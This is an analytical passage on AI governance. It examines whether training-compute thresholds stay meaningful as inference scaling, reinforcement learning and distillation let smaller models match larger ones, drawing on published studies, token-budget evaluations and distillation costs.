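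Ord worries about how this affects AI companies' costs and AI progress, but it also affects the compute count. When reinforcement learning is a small part of training compute, a developer can increase it tenfold with hardly any effect on the total. Once it is half of training compute, further increases push the model towards the threshold just as increases in pre-training do.

### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees that inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve, and that reinforcement learning works largely by making longer outputs useful. It disagrees about how long the cost lasts and how confidently anyone can state the returns.

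The price of reaching a fixed level of performance falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, because developers train smaller models to match larger ones, shorten the models' reasoning and run them on better chips. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score. Its tokens cost more, so the total price fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year at that rate. Epoch warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, which may exaggerate the trend.

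Epoch points out that Ord took his slopes for the returns to reinforcement learning from a few points on charts without numbers, and that better methods can change the slope. It cites the study by Khatri and colleagues, whose improved recipe, ScaleRL, had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100, the same as for inference. ScaleRL was run at far smaller scales than o1 and o3, so this result shows how sensitive Ord's figure is but doesn't provide a better estimate.

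Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 chip-hours to find out whether reinforcement learning follows a predictable curve. They fitted

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R is the share of test problems solved after C units of compute and R₀ is its starting value. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. With B equal to 1, ten times C_mid gives 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times gives 99%. For one model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

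The ceiling depended on the training recipe. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Two developers could therefore start with the same base model, spend the same compute on reinforcement learning, and get lasting differences in ability. The curve also assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. A larger model reached a higher ceiling, and harder or more varied problems might also raise it, so the flattening doesn't mean that reinforcement learning as a whole is nearing its limit.

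The dispute about persistence matters more to a regulator than the exact slope. If Epoch is right about prices, an ability that only well-funded users can afford when a model is released will be affordable to many more people a year or two later, even if no model crosses a training-compute threshold in that time.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

GRPO learns only from problems that the model sometimes solves, so it may do no more than make existing abilities reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing trained models with their base models at different numbers of attempts per problem. If training adds abilities, the trained model should still solve more problems when both models have hundreds of attempts.

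Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every maths benchmark. On a set of science and maths problems that Google had compiled to test its Minerva model, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems in 128 attempts than its reinforcement-trained version. The pattern also appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. As reinforcement learning continued, the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

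For example, a base model might solve one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from 96% to 50%.

Lucky guesses could have helped the base models in maths, so Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, and for 5 of the 6 they could judge in AIME. The AIME sample is very small, but the GSM8K sample makes luck an unlikely explanation for most of the result.

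Later work weakens the general conclusion. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on maths problems. Their maths results mostly matched those of Yue and colleagues. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved before training, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) also reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 in three model families. In that method, a teacher guides the model on problems near or beyond the model's limit, so at least some of the new ability comes from the teacher.

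Cheng and colleagues also looked at how the Qwen model solved problems. After training, it used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its solutions followed a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base attempts compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster search. This suggests that the model may have learned new strategies in training, but 16 attempts are too few to show that, because a strategy the base model uses 1% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 85% of the time.

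Their own theory doesn't require the model to learn new strategies. If training raises a problem's success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, pass@1024 rises from about 10% to nearly 100%, even though the model could always solve the problem in principle. Pass@k therefore can't show whether training created an ability or made an existing one common enough to detect. In its reply to Ord, Epoch makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning has made possible some long tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference. None of these pass@k studies tests tasks that long.

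Whether reinforcement learning creates an ability or only makes an existing one reliable matters less to a regulator than to a theorist. Someone who can check answers automatically can get much of the benefit of reinforcement learning by sampling the base model many times. Where checking is slow or dangerous, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts is useless, but one that succeeds half the time is useful, so making an ability reliable is as good as creating it. But developers train on problems that are easy to check, and the effect on other problems is unpredictable. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma models identical maths training, and the models' performance moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside maths.

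### A growing share of training compute

Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Post-training made up about 5% of R1's training compute and apparently half of Grok 4's. Epoch mentions an estimate that companies could increase compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. In September 2025, it expected that pace to last little more than a year, because reinforcement learning would soon dominate the cost of training.

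Epoch thinks OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although every earlier GPT had used more than the one before. Reasoning techniques had made it possible to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match the result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

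OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch, it didn't because a larger model takes longer to run through each practice problem, the company lacked enough suitable problems, and competitors such as Anthropic left it little time for experiments. The saving applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

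If Epoch is right, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it is better at many useful tasks, including programming and search. Thresholds are based on the opposite assumption, that models trained with more compute are more capable. The reversal could be temporary, since Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to do more post-training productively.

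Research has not settled how the best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning changes as budgets grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning should receive a growing share as the total budget increases. In the simplified model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share first rises and then falls. Neither result is strong evidence about training runs near the thresholds.

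Outsiders can do little to check these estimates for leading companies, whose data on reinforcement learning Ord describes as often confidential. Open projects publish more. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, puts the cost of training its 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, or about 1.4 million chip-hours at $2 each. Post-training took about nine days, partly because the developers ran each stage several times to find good settings. They later released Olmo 3.1 Think, whose reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on 200 chips, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. That run used about 134,000 chip-hours, about a tenth of the earlier total.

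Even a published total would not show how a developer divided its reinforcement-learning compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) separates this compute into generating attempts, updating the weights and grading. In its experiments with small Qwen models, the best division depended on the model size, compute budget, grading method and test. It therefore recommends that developers report how they divided the compute as well as the total FLOP, which would also let outsiders estimate how much a given amount of reinforcement learning had improved a model's abilities.

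## How much inference compute replaces training compute

Reinforcement learning has made long answers more useful, so developers can now improve results by using more compute either during training or each time someone uses the model. The exchange rate between the two is the increase in inference compute needed to keep performance the same after a given cut in training compute. With a reliable rate, a regulator could work out how far below a training-compute threshold a model can be and still match a model above it. Published estimates are fairly close for a tenfold cut in training compute, but there is hardly any evidence for a thousandfold cut.

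### Curves of equal performance

AI systems can be plotted on a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. The points that score, say, 70% on a test form a curve of equal performance, and the slope at any point on it is the exchange rate between the two kinds of compute. If ten times the training compute would add 12 points to a system's score and ten times the inference compute would add 8, replacing a tenfold increase in training compute takes 12/8 = 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or about 32 times as much.

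Because those two gains change, real curves look more like an L than a straight diagonal line, and inference compute can replace training compute only around the bend. The vertical arm marks the least training compute with which a model can reach the score, however long it runs. The horizontal arm marks the least inference compute, because even the best-trained model has to produce one answer. If the gains were constant, the curve would be straight and enough inference could replace any amount of training.

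A formula from Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, shows where the upright arm comes from. They model the loss on a task when a model has k attempts at each question:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. More attempts shrink only the last term. If the terms for size and data together exceed what the target loss allows, no number of attempts will reach that loss.

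A made-up example shows how quickly the exchange rate between training and inference compute worsens. Suppose a system falls 10 units short of perfection, 5 from limited training compute and 5 from limited inference compute, and ten times as much of either kind halves its share. Cutting training compute to about a third raises the training share to 7.1. To keep the total at 10, the inference share has to fall to 2.9, which takes 6 times the inference compute. Cutting training compute to an eighth takes about 880 times the inference compute. Cutting it to a tenth raises the training share to 10, so no amount of inference compute is enough. An exchange rate measured over a small cut is therefore not a safe guide to a large one.

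Roberts and colleagues found that a developer who expects to sample repeatedly should train a much smaller model on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. One pass through a model with 70 billion parameters takes as much compute as 70 passes through a model with 1 billion, so a small model gets many more attempts from the same inference budget. The researchers trained some models this way and confirmed that these did better. Two models with the same training compute can therefore need very different amounts of inference to reach the same score. The formula was fitted to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters on simple tests, so its constants are a poor guide to models near the thresholds, but the main result is still relevant to how developers might plan for heavy inference. The researchers also assume that someone can always recognise a correct answer.

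### The rules from 2023

Villalobos and Atkinson made the first general estimates by studying five techniques, including repeated sampling, pruning (removing a trained model's least important weights) and tree search in games. They arrived at three rules for models like GPT-4.

| Kind of task | Training compute saved | Extra inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, unless they need specific facts or very narrow skills | about 1 order | 1 to 2 orders |
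| Reasoning in sequence, or tasks that split into easier parts | about 2 orders | 2 to 3 orders |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap attempts | 3 to 4 orders | 5 to 6 orders |

These rules predate reasoning models, and the evidence for the last one was weak from the start. It relies on AlphaCode's results in programming contests, and Villalobos and Atkinson extended the fitted curve over twice the range of their data. On Minerva's maths problems, extra samples eventually stopped helping. When AlphaCode could submit only ten programs per problem, extra inference could save at most about 1 order of magnitude of training compute, and this took 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson also expected the techniques in most combinations to interfere with each other, so that even a good combination would save no more than 2 or 3 orders of magnitude of training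 compute unless answers were easy to check.

The rules compare a small system's inference compute with that of the larger system it matches, rather than with its own normal use. In the AlphaCode example, a model with a tenth of the training compute used 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute than the larger model. The increase over its own normal use was larger, at 3 orders of magnitude according to Villalobos and Atkinson, because a smaller model normally uses less inference compute.

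Another technique that Villalobos and Atkinson describe has become more useful for avoiding a threshold since 2023. Developers can train a smaller model on more text, which takes more training compute but reduces the compute needed for each answer. At most, this divides inference compute by about 5 and multiplies training compute by about 16. Villalobos and Atkinson thought nobody could do the reverse to save training compute, because developers were already using as little of it as possible. Since then, developers have moved towards smaller models trained on more text. A developer who wanted to stay below a threshold could now go back to a larger model trained on less text, and might divide training compute by up to 16 while using 5 times the inference compute per token.

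### The Hex experiment

Part of the evidence behind the 2023 rules comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method of learning through self-play. The network suggests promising moves, a tree search looks ahead at the positions they lead to, and the network learns from the resulting games. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks at different stages of training and had them play each other to give each an Elo rating, which is used in chess to predict who will win.

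During training, the search always used 64 nodes, or positions, per move. For testing on the 9×9 board, Jones varied this from 1 to 512. Each snapshot's rating followed an S-curve as the search grew, so there was a limit to how much search could raise it. For the same rating, ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the search, until the better-trained network was examining only one node, the minimum.

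Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less compute at inference than in training, and was surprised that the two traded off so evenly. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to deal with the current board position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up. The same presumably applies when a language model answers a single question.

Villalobos and Atkinson repeated the analysis and got a different rate, which also changed with the standard of play. Among weak players, reducing training compute by 1 order of magnitude required increasing search compute by slightly more than 1.6 orders of magnitude, or about 40 times. Among strong players, 1.1 orders of magnitude more search compute replaced 1.6 orders of magnitude of training compute, because larger networks could not reach perfect play without some search. At perfect play the trade-off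 disappeared, and a single combination of training and search compute minimized both.

Two analyses of the same small game, Hex, give rates of 15 and 40 for ordinary play. Jones's largest training runs used about 10^17 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the European threshold, and Hex has a definite winner, unlike most language tasks. The shape of the curves probably carries over to language models better than the specific rates do.

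### Ord's argument about deployment

Toby Ord used these findings to argue that growing use of inference compute at deployment could derail governance based on training compute. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he estimates that using ten times the inference compute is often worth somewhere between half an order of magnitude and a full order of extra pre-training, and suggests 0.7 orders as a rule of thumb. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, might then perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, ten times the Californian threshold, if its users increased inference compute by 4 orders of magnitude.

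His example fits the upper half of his range. The table shows how much more inference a 10^24 model would need at each rate, if that rate stayed constant.

| Performance to match | 1 order of training per order of inference | 0.7 orders | 0.5 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,000 times | 19,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

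Even the largest increase in inference compute in the table is affordable for a single important question. For the example model with 100 billion parameters, a single Nvidia A100 running at full speed would take about a week to perform a million times the compute of a thousand-token answer. Cost becomes an obstacle only for someone who wants many such answers.

The weak point in Ord's example is its assumption that inference compute always replaces training compute at the same rate. He cites Jones, and Villalobos and Atkinson, for that rate, so it is the inverse of their finding and not an independent estimate. They found that substitution worked over about one order of magnitude of training compute on most language tasks, while his example needs three. By their rules, only tasks with easily checked answers allow a saving that large, and it takes 5 or 6 orders of magnitude more inference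 instead of 4. If the increase in inference is measured from the small model's own normal use, the AlphaCode example saves only a third of an order of magnitude of training per order of inference. At that rate, Ord's example would need 9 orders of magnitude more inference.

Other writers simplify the 2023 rules further. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* drops the "somewhat more than" and treats the trade as one for one. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) does the same. This barely affects Epoch's argument, because Epoch needs the rate only near current levels of use and accepts that the trade-off eventually breaks down. Over three orders of magnitude, though, rates of 1 and 0.5 give results that differ by a factor of a thousand.

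Ord acknowledges that many techniques reach plateaus, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference might waste most of it. But he expects developers to raise these plateaus, and points out that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Because o3 and o1-mini are different models, that comparison can't show how far either one improves with more inference. Ord expects the largest gains on tasks that people would need to reason through methodically or for a long time, or whose solutions can be checked objectively.

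### Ruiloba Portilla's analysis of public results

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) tests Ord's argument on a large collection of public results. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The paper combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The main charts cover four tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), AIME 2025 (maths), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the test runs into eight bands by the number of tokens the models wrote, and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

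For models released in each half-year, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most tests they reached their best score at a larger number of tokens. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. When Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by training compute instead, those with more of it scored higher at every token budget. He concludes that top performance still requires both training and inference compute, and that training-compute thresholds remain useful. He also says the results slightly weaken the concern that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^27.

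The levelling-off is weaker evidence than it looks. Each point is a different model, so a flat line doesn't prove that any particular model stops improving when it writes more. Models that do poorly on the questions may also write more, so the highest token bands could include some weak models. The data cover only single runs of each test, which leaves out repeated sampling and filtering, as Ruiloba Portilla notes.

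#### Checking the headline rate

The post reports that saving 1 order of magnitude of training compute requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. This estimate comes from GPQA Diamond, where models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. But the ratio of those token counts is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25. Perhaps a factor of 14 was mistakenly written as 1.4 orders.

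The result is also measured in tokens, not FLOP, and a token takes less compute on a smaller model. If the 10^24 models were scaled down equally in size and training data, they would have 3.2 times fewer parameters than the 10^25 models. Generating 14.4 times as many tokens would then take 4.6 times as many FLOP, or 0.66 orders of magnitude. If the models were the same size and differed only in training data, the rate would stay at 1.16. Ruiloba Portilla sees the published figure as agreeing with Villalobos and Atkinson, who expected 1 to 2 orders of magnitude of inference compute. With both corrections, the figure probably falls below their range, so inference would be a better substitute for training than the post suggests.

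Even the corrected figure is rough. Each compute band is half an order of magnitude wide, so models in two bands that start one order apart can differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders. Most developers of closed models also don't publish their training compute, so Epoch has to estimate it.

The models being compared also differ in more than compute. The token counts are totals for a test of 198 questions, so they come to at most about 560 tokens per question for the larger models, roughly the length of a short explanation, and 8,100 for the smaller ones, which is typical of a reasoning model. The comparison is therefore probably between large ordinary models and smaller reasoning models, so it attributes to extra tokens some gains that come from reinforcement learning. A model that scores 70% on GPQA Diamond with so little training compute is also likely to be recent and to benefit from better training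 methods, while a larger model that reaches the same score in a few hundred tokens may be older. Both effects make inference compute look like a better substitute for training compute than it is.

Release dates can also make training compute look more effective than it is. If the models with the most training compute in a token band are also the newest, they may score higher partly because of better data and methods. Ruiloba Portilla analysed release date and training compute separately because there were too few runs to group by both.

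Selecting the ten best scores in each band also favors bands with more runs, even if their models are no better on the whole. The top ten of 100 runs are exceptional, but the top ten of 12 are close to average. A regulator has good reason to look at the best small models instead of the typical ones, but a fair comparison would take the same share of models from each band or correct for the number of runs.

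#### The gpt-oss comparison

The part of the analysis that compares gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b avoids most of these problems. OpenAI released these two open-weight reasoning models on the same day, and the larger took 9 times as much compute to train. Both are mixture-of-experts models, so they use only some of their parameters on each token, 5.1 billion in the larger model and 3.6 billion in the smaller. A token therefore takes only 1.4 times as much compute on the larger model, so counting tokens is nearly as good as counting FLOP.

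Ruiloba Portilla compared the larger and smaller models at low and high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, it also gained 5.15 times as much from extra tokens as the smaller model did. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to gain more on harder tests, though not always. If this pattern holds generally, inference is a poor substitute for training on the difficult tasks that regulators worry about most, because a small model gains little from the extra tokens.

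The post describes the 5.15 ratio as the gain per additional token, but the calculation uses the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. Each model's slope also comes from only two scores, so the ratio is very sensitive to error when the smaller model hardly improves. For example, if the larger model gained 10 points and the smaller one 2, an error of one point in the smaller model's gain could put the ratio anywhere between 3.3 and 10. Nor is the ratio an exchange rate between inference and training compute, which would compare the gain from extra tokens with the gain from extra training. Ruiloba Portilla calculated both gains but discusses only the gain from extra tokens.

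### Experiments that hold more things constant

Checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training, allow a cleaner comparison because the model's size and design stay the same. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested checkpoints of OLMo-2-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, on adversarial versions of school maths problems. The researchers added "Wait," to the model's answers to keep it working, and measured how much inference compute each checkpoint needed to solve a given number of problems. Later checkpoints needed less, which confirms the trade-off within a single model.

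Researchers at Huawei and the University of Waterloo applied the same idea to save money. In *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026), they stop training early and make up the difference with extra inference. Their best result was a 92% reduction in training compute with no loss of accuracy, which is a factor of 12.5, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. This best case is close to the span that Villalobos and Atkinson expected for most language tasks.

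*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a much larger reduction in compute. On two sets of maths problems, small models with carefully chosen inference methods beat much larger ones while using 100 to 1,000 times less compute for pre-training and inference combined. They also used less compute for inference alone. However, the researchers optimised how the small models used inference, while the larger ones simply wrote out one chain of thought. A curve of equal performance assumes that every system on it makes the best use of its compute. The larger models did not, so the result can't give an exchange rate between training and inference compute, although it does show how well a small model can do on problems of this kind.

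### Token budgets in long tasks

Most of this evidence comes from questions that a model can answer in a few thousand tokens, but an agent that repairs software or attacks a computer network can use millions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested such agents with far more tokens than usual.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) evaluated six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five tests. The models could submit many answers, and the software summarised old material when the conversation grew too long. The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit above the highest typically used in published evaluations. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, puts the gains on a common scale.

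| Test | Usual limit | Limit in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

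McFadyen and colleagues describe both software tests as having little left to gain. TerminalBench seems that way mainly because its limit rose by only 37%. All six models' scores were still rising at the new limit, almost as steeply as on FrontierMath. On HealthBench, raising the limit more than 600-fold made almost no difference, so extra inference compute there replaces almost no training compute.

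These gains are probably somewhat too high. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model wasn't told which one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most tests. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled, up to the limit of 50 million tokens. Agents solved around 8% of the tasks only after the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million. An attempt at the full budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Newer models kept improving at large budgets, while older ones gained less. AISI cautions that the result may not apply elsewhere, and cites METR work suggesting that some software tasks don't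 show the same steady gains.

AISI also expressed the gain as a time horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons at the smaller budget were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, using 20 times the tokens was equivalent to about 13 months of progress. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because AISI gives the longest task in its set as 12 hours. Two of the newest models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, already solved nearly all of the longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens, which leaves little room to measure any gain from a larger budget.

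Longer exercises better show the limits. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' results, a later version levelled off before 100 million, but only after it had completed most of the attack. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model they tried on this exercise, also levelled off, apparently because it could not get any further.

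None of the AISI studies measures how much inference compute replaces a given amount of training compute, because they compare models by release date and not by training compute. But they suggest that the range over which extra inference helps is growing. On FrontierMath, for example, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the newer ones kept improving up to 10 million tokens. Ord's prediction that developers would raise the plateaus therefore looks right for some tasks. The effect on a threshold depends on why newer models make better use of tokens. If the improvement requires more training compute, a model below the threshold will still stop benefiting from extra inference sooner than one above it. If the improvement comes from better reinforcement learning and memory management, developers can give the same ability to a model below the threshold. Testing models like the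 two gpt-oss models with up to 50 million tokens would help to distinguish between these explanations.

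## Distillation and synthetic data

Extra inference compute improves one answer at a time and has to be used again for every question. Distillation can make part of that improvement permanent by training a student model on good answers from a larger or slower teacher. These answers are a kind of synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. Distillation undermines a training-compute threshold more when a model learns from its own slower, better answers than when it learns from a teacher above the threshold, because someone must first have trained that teacher.

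### From teacher to student

DeepSeek made a set of distilled models alongside R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this took four steps:

1. An unfinished version of R1 wrote several solutions to each of a large number of problems with known answers.
2. DeepSeek threw out the wrong solutions, using fixed rules or another model that compared each solution with the known answer. It also threw out solutions that mixed languages or were hard to read.
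3. About 600,000 solutions remained, and DeepSeek added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks.
4. It fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on the whole set, going through it two or three times.

The examples average 5,355 tokens because most include the teacher's reasoning, so the set totals 4.3 billion tokens. The table uses the formulas 6ND and 2N to estimate the compute behind a student with 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Alibaba has reported training Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, and the last row assumes that the student's base model was trained on all of them.

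| Stage | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training the teacher's base model | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Writing the examples that DeepSeek kept | 3 × 10^20 |
| Fine-tuning the student | 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 |
| Pre-training the student's base model | 3.5 × 10^24 |

Fine-tuning added less than 0.1% to the student's training compute. Writing the examples probably took little compute as well, although the table excludes discarded solutions. DeepSeek says that creating the data took 5,000 of the 147,000 chip-hours it spent on R1-Zero and R1.

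In the last row, the student has about a twentieth of the teacher's parameters, but its pre-training took roughly as much compute as the teacher's. A student that takes little compute to run may therefore have taken a lot to train.

### Orca, R1's students and s1

Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023, is an early example. Its developers fine-tuned a LLaMA model on 6 million answers, with detailed explanations, that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had given to a varied set of questions. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, about 2.5% of the LLaMA model's original training compute. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues guessed that ChatGPT had taken between 4 and 24 times as much training compute as Orca, and used the middle of that range, 10, as the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). By the estimate they cite, GPT-4 took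 about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold and more than 200 times Orca's total.

R1's students show how much the result depends on the subject.

| Model | AIME 2024 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
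| Same 32-billion base, reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on competition maths. On the science questions, it scored far below GPT-4o and not much above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Those questions require a lot of knowledge, which a small model has less room to store.

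The 32-billion-parameter model scored an average of 13 points higher on four tests when it was trained to copy R1 than when it went through more than 10,000 steps of its own reinforcement learning. The gap was smaller in a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, where a distilled 24-billion-parameter model averaged less than 2 points more than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on its distilled models but expects that doing so would improve them substantially.

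Students may also need far fewer examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality. The resulting model beat o1-preview, an early version of o1, by up to 27% on competition maths. It scored 50% on AIME 2024, and 57% when the software added "Wait" whenever the model was about to end its reasoning. If the examples were about as long as DeepSeek's, one pass through them took around 10^18 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the European threshold.

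A thousand examples can't teach a model much maths that it doesn't already know. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the reasoning ability was latent in the pre-trained weights, and this seems right, given how much R1's base model also gained from a few thousand examples. If so, the examples mainly taught the model how to work through problems. That makes it hard to protect a teacher model by restricting access to it, because anyone who can see its reasoning on a thousand questions has enough examples.

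### Where students fall short

DeepSeek reports only maths, science and programming scores for its students. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested students on a wider range of tasks in *Scale or Reason?*. They had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer the same questions with reasoning on and then off, and trained Qwen2.5 students of five sizes on one set of answers or the other. After training on reasoning examples on general topics, the largest student came within 5 points of the teacher on multiple-choice tests, but fell 10 points short on open-ended general questions and 17 points short on open-ended maths.

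Students lost more when all the training examples were about maths. The table gives their average scores on general open-ended tests, such as reading comprehension and following instructions.

| Maths examples used | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 31.8 | 50.8 | 59.8 | 66.5 | 70.8 |
| Full reasoning | 8.2 | 38.3 | 48.6 | 60.4 | 69.2 |

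Both rows use the same questions, so the loss comes from learning to reason at length rather than from the subject. The loss nearly disappears in the largest student. On general multiple-choice tests, the two largest students did better with the reasoning examples.

Boizard and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reasoning examples justify the extra compute, since they are 5 to 20 times as long as short answers. With equal compute for fine-tuning, a larger student trained on short answers usually did at least as well as a smaller one trained on reasoning. But their totals leave out pre-training, which makes up most of the compute counted towards a threshold. On open-ended maths, the 3-billion-parameter student trained on reasoning scored 55.4, against 53.6 for the 14-billion-parameter student trained on short answers. If Alibaba pre-trained both on the same amount of text, the larger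 one took 4.7 times as much compute, so the reasoning examples had a CEG of at least 4.7 on that test, measured against short answers from the same teacher.

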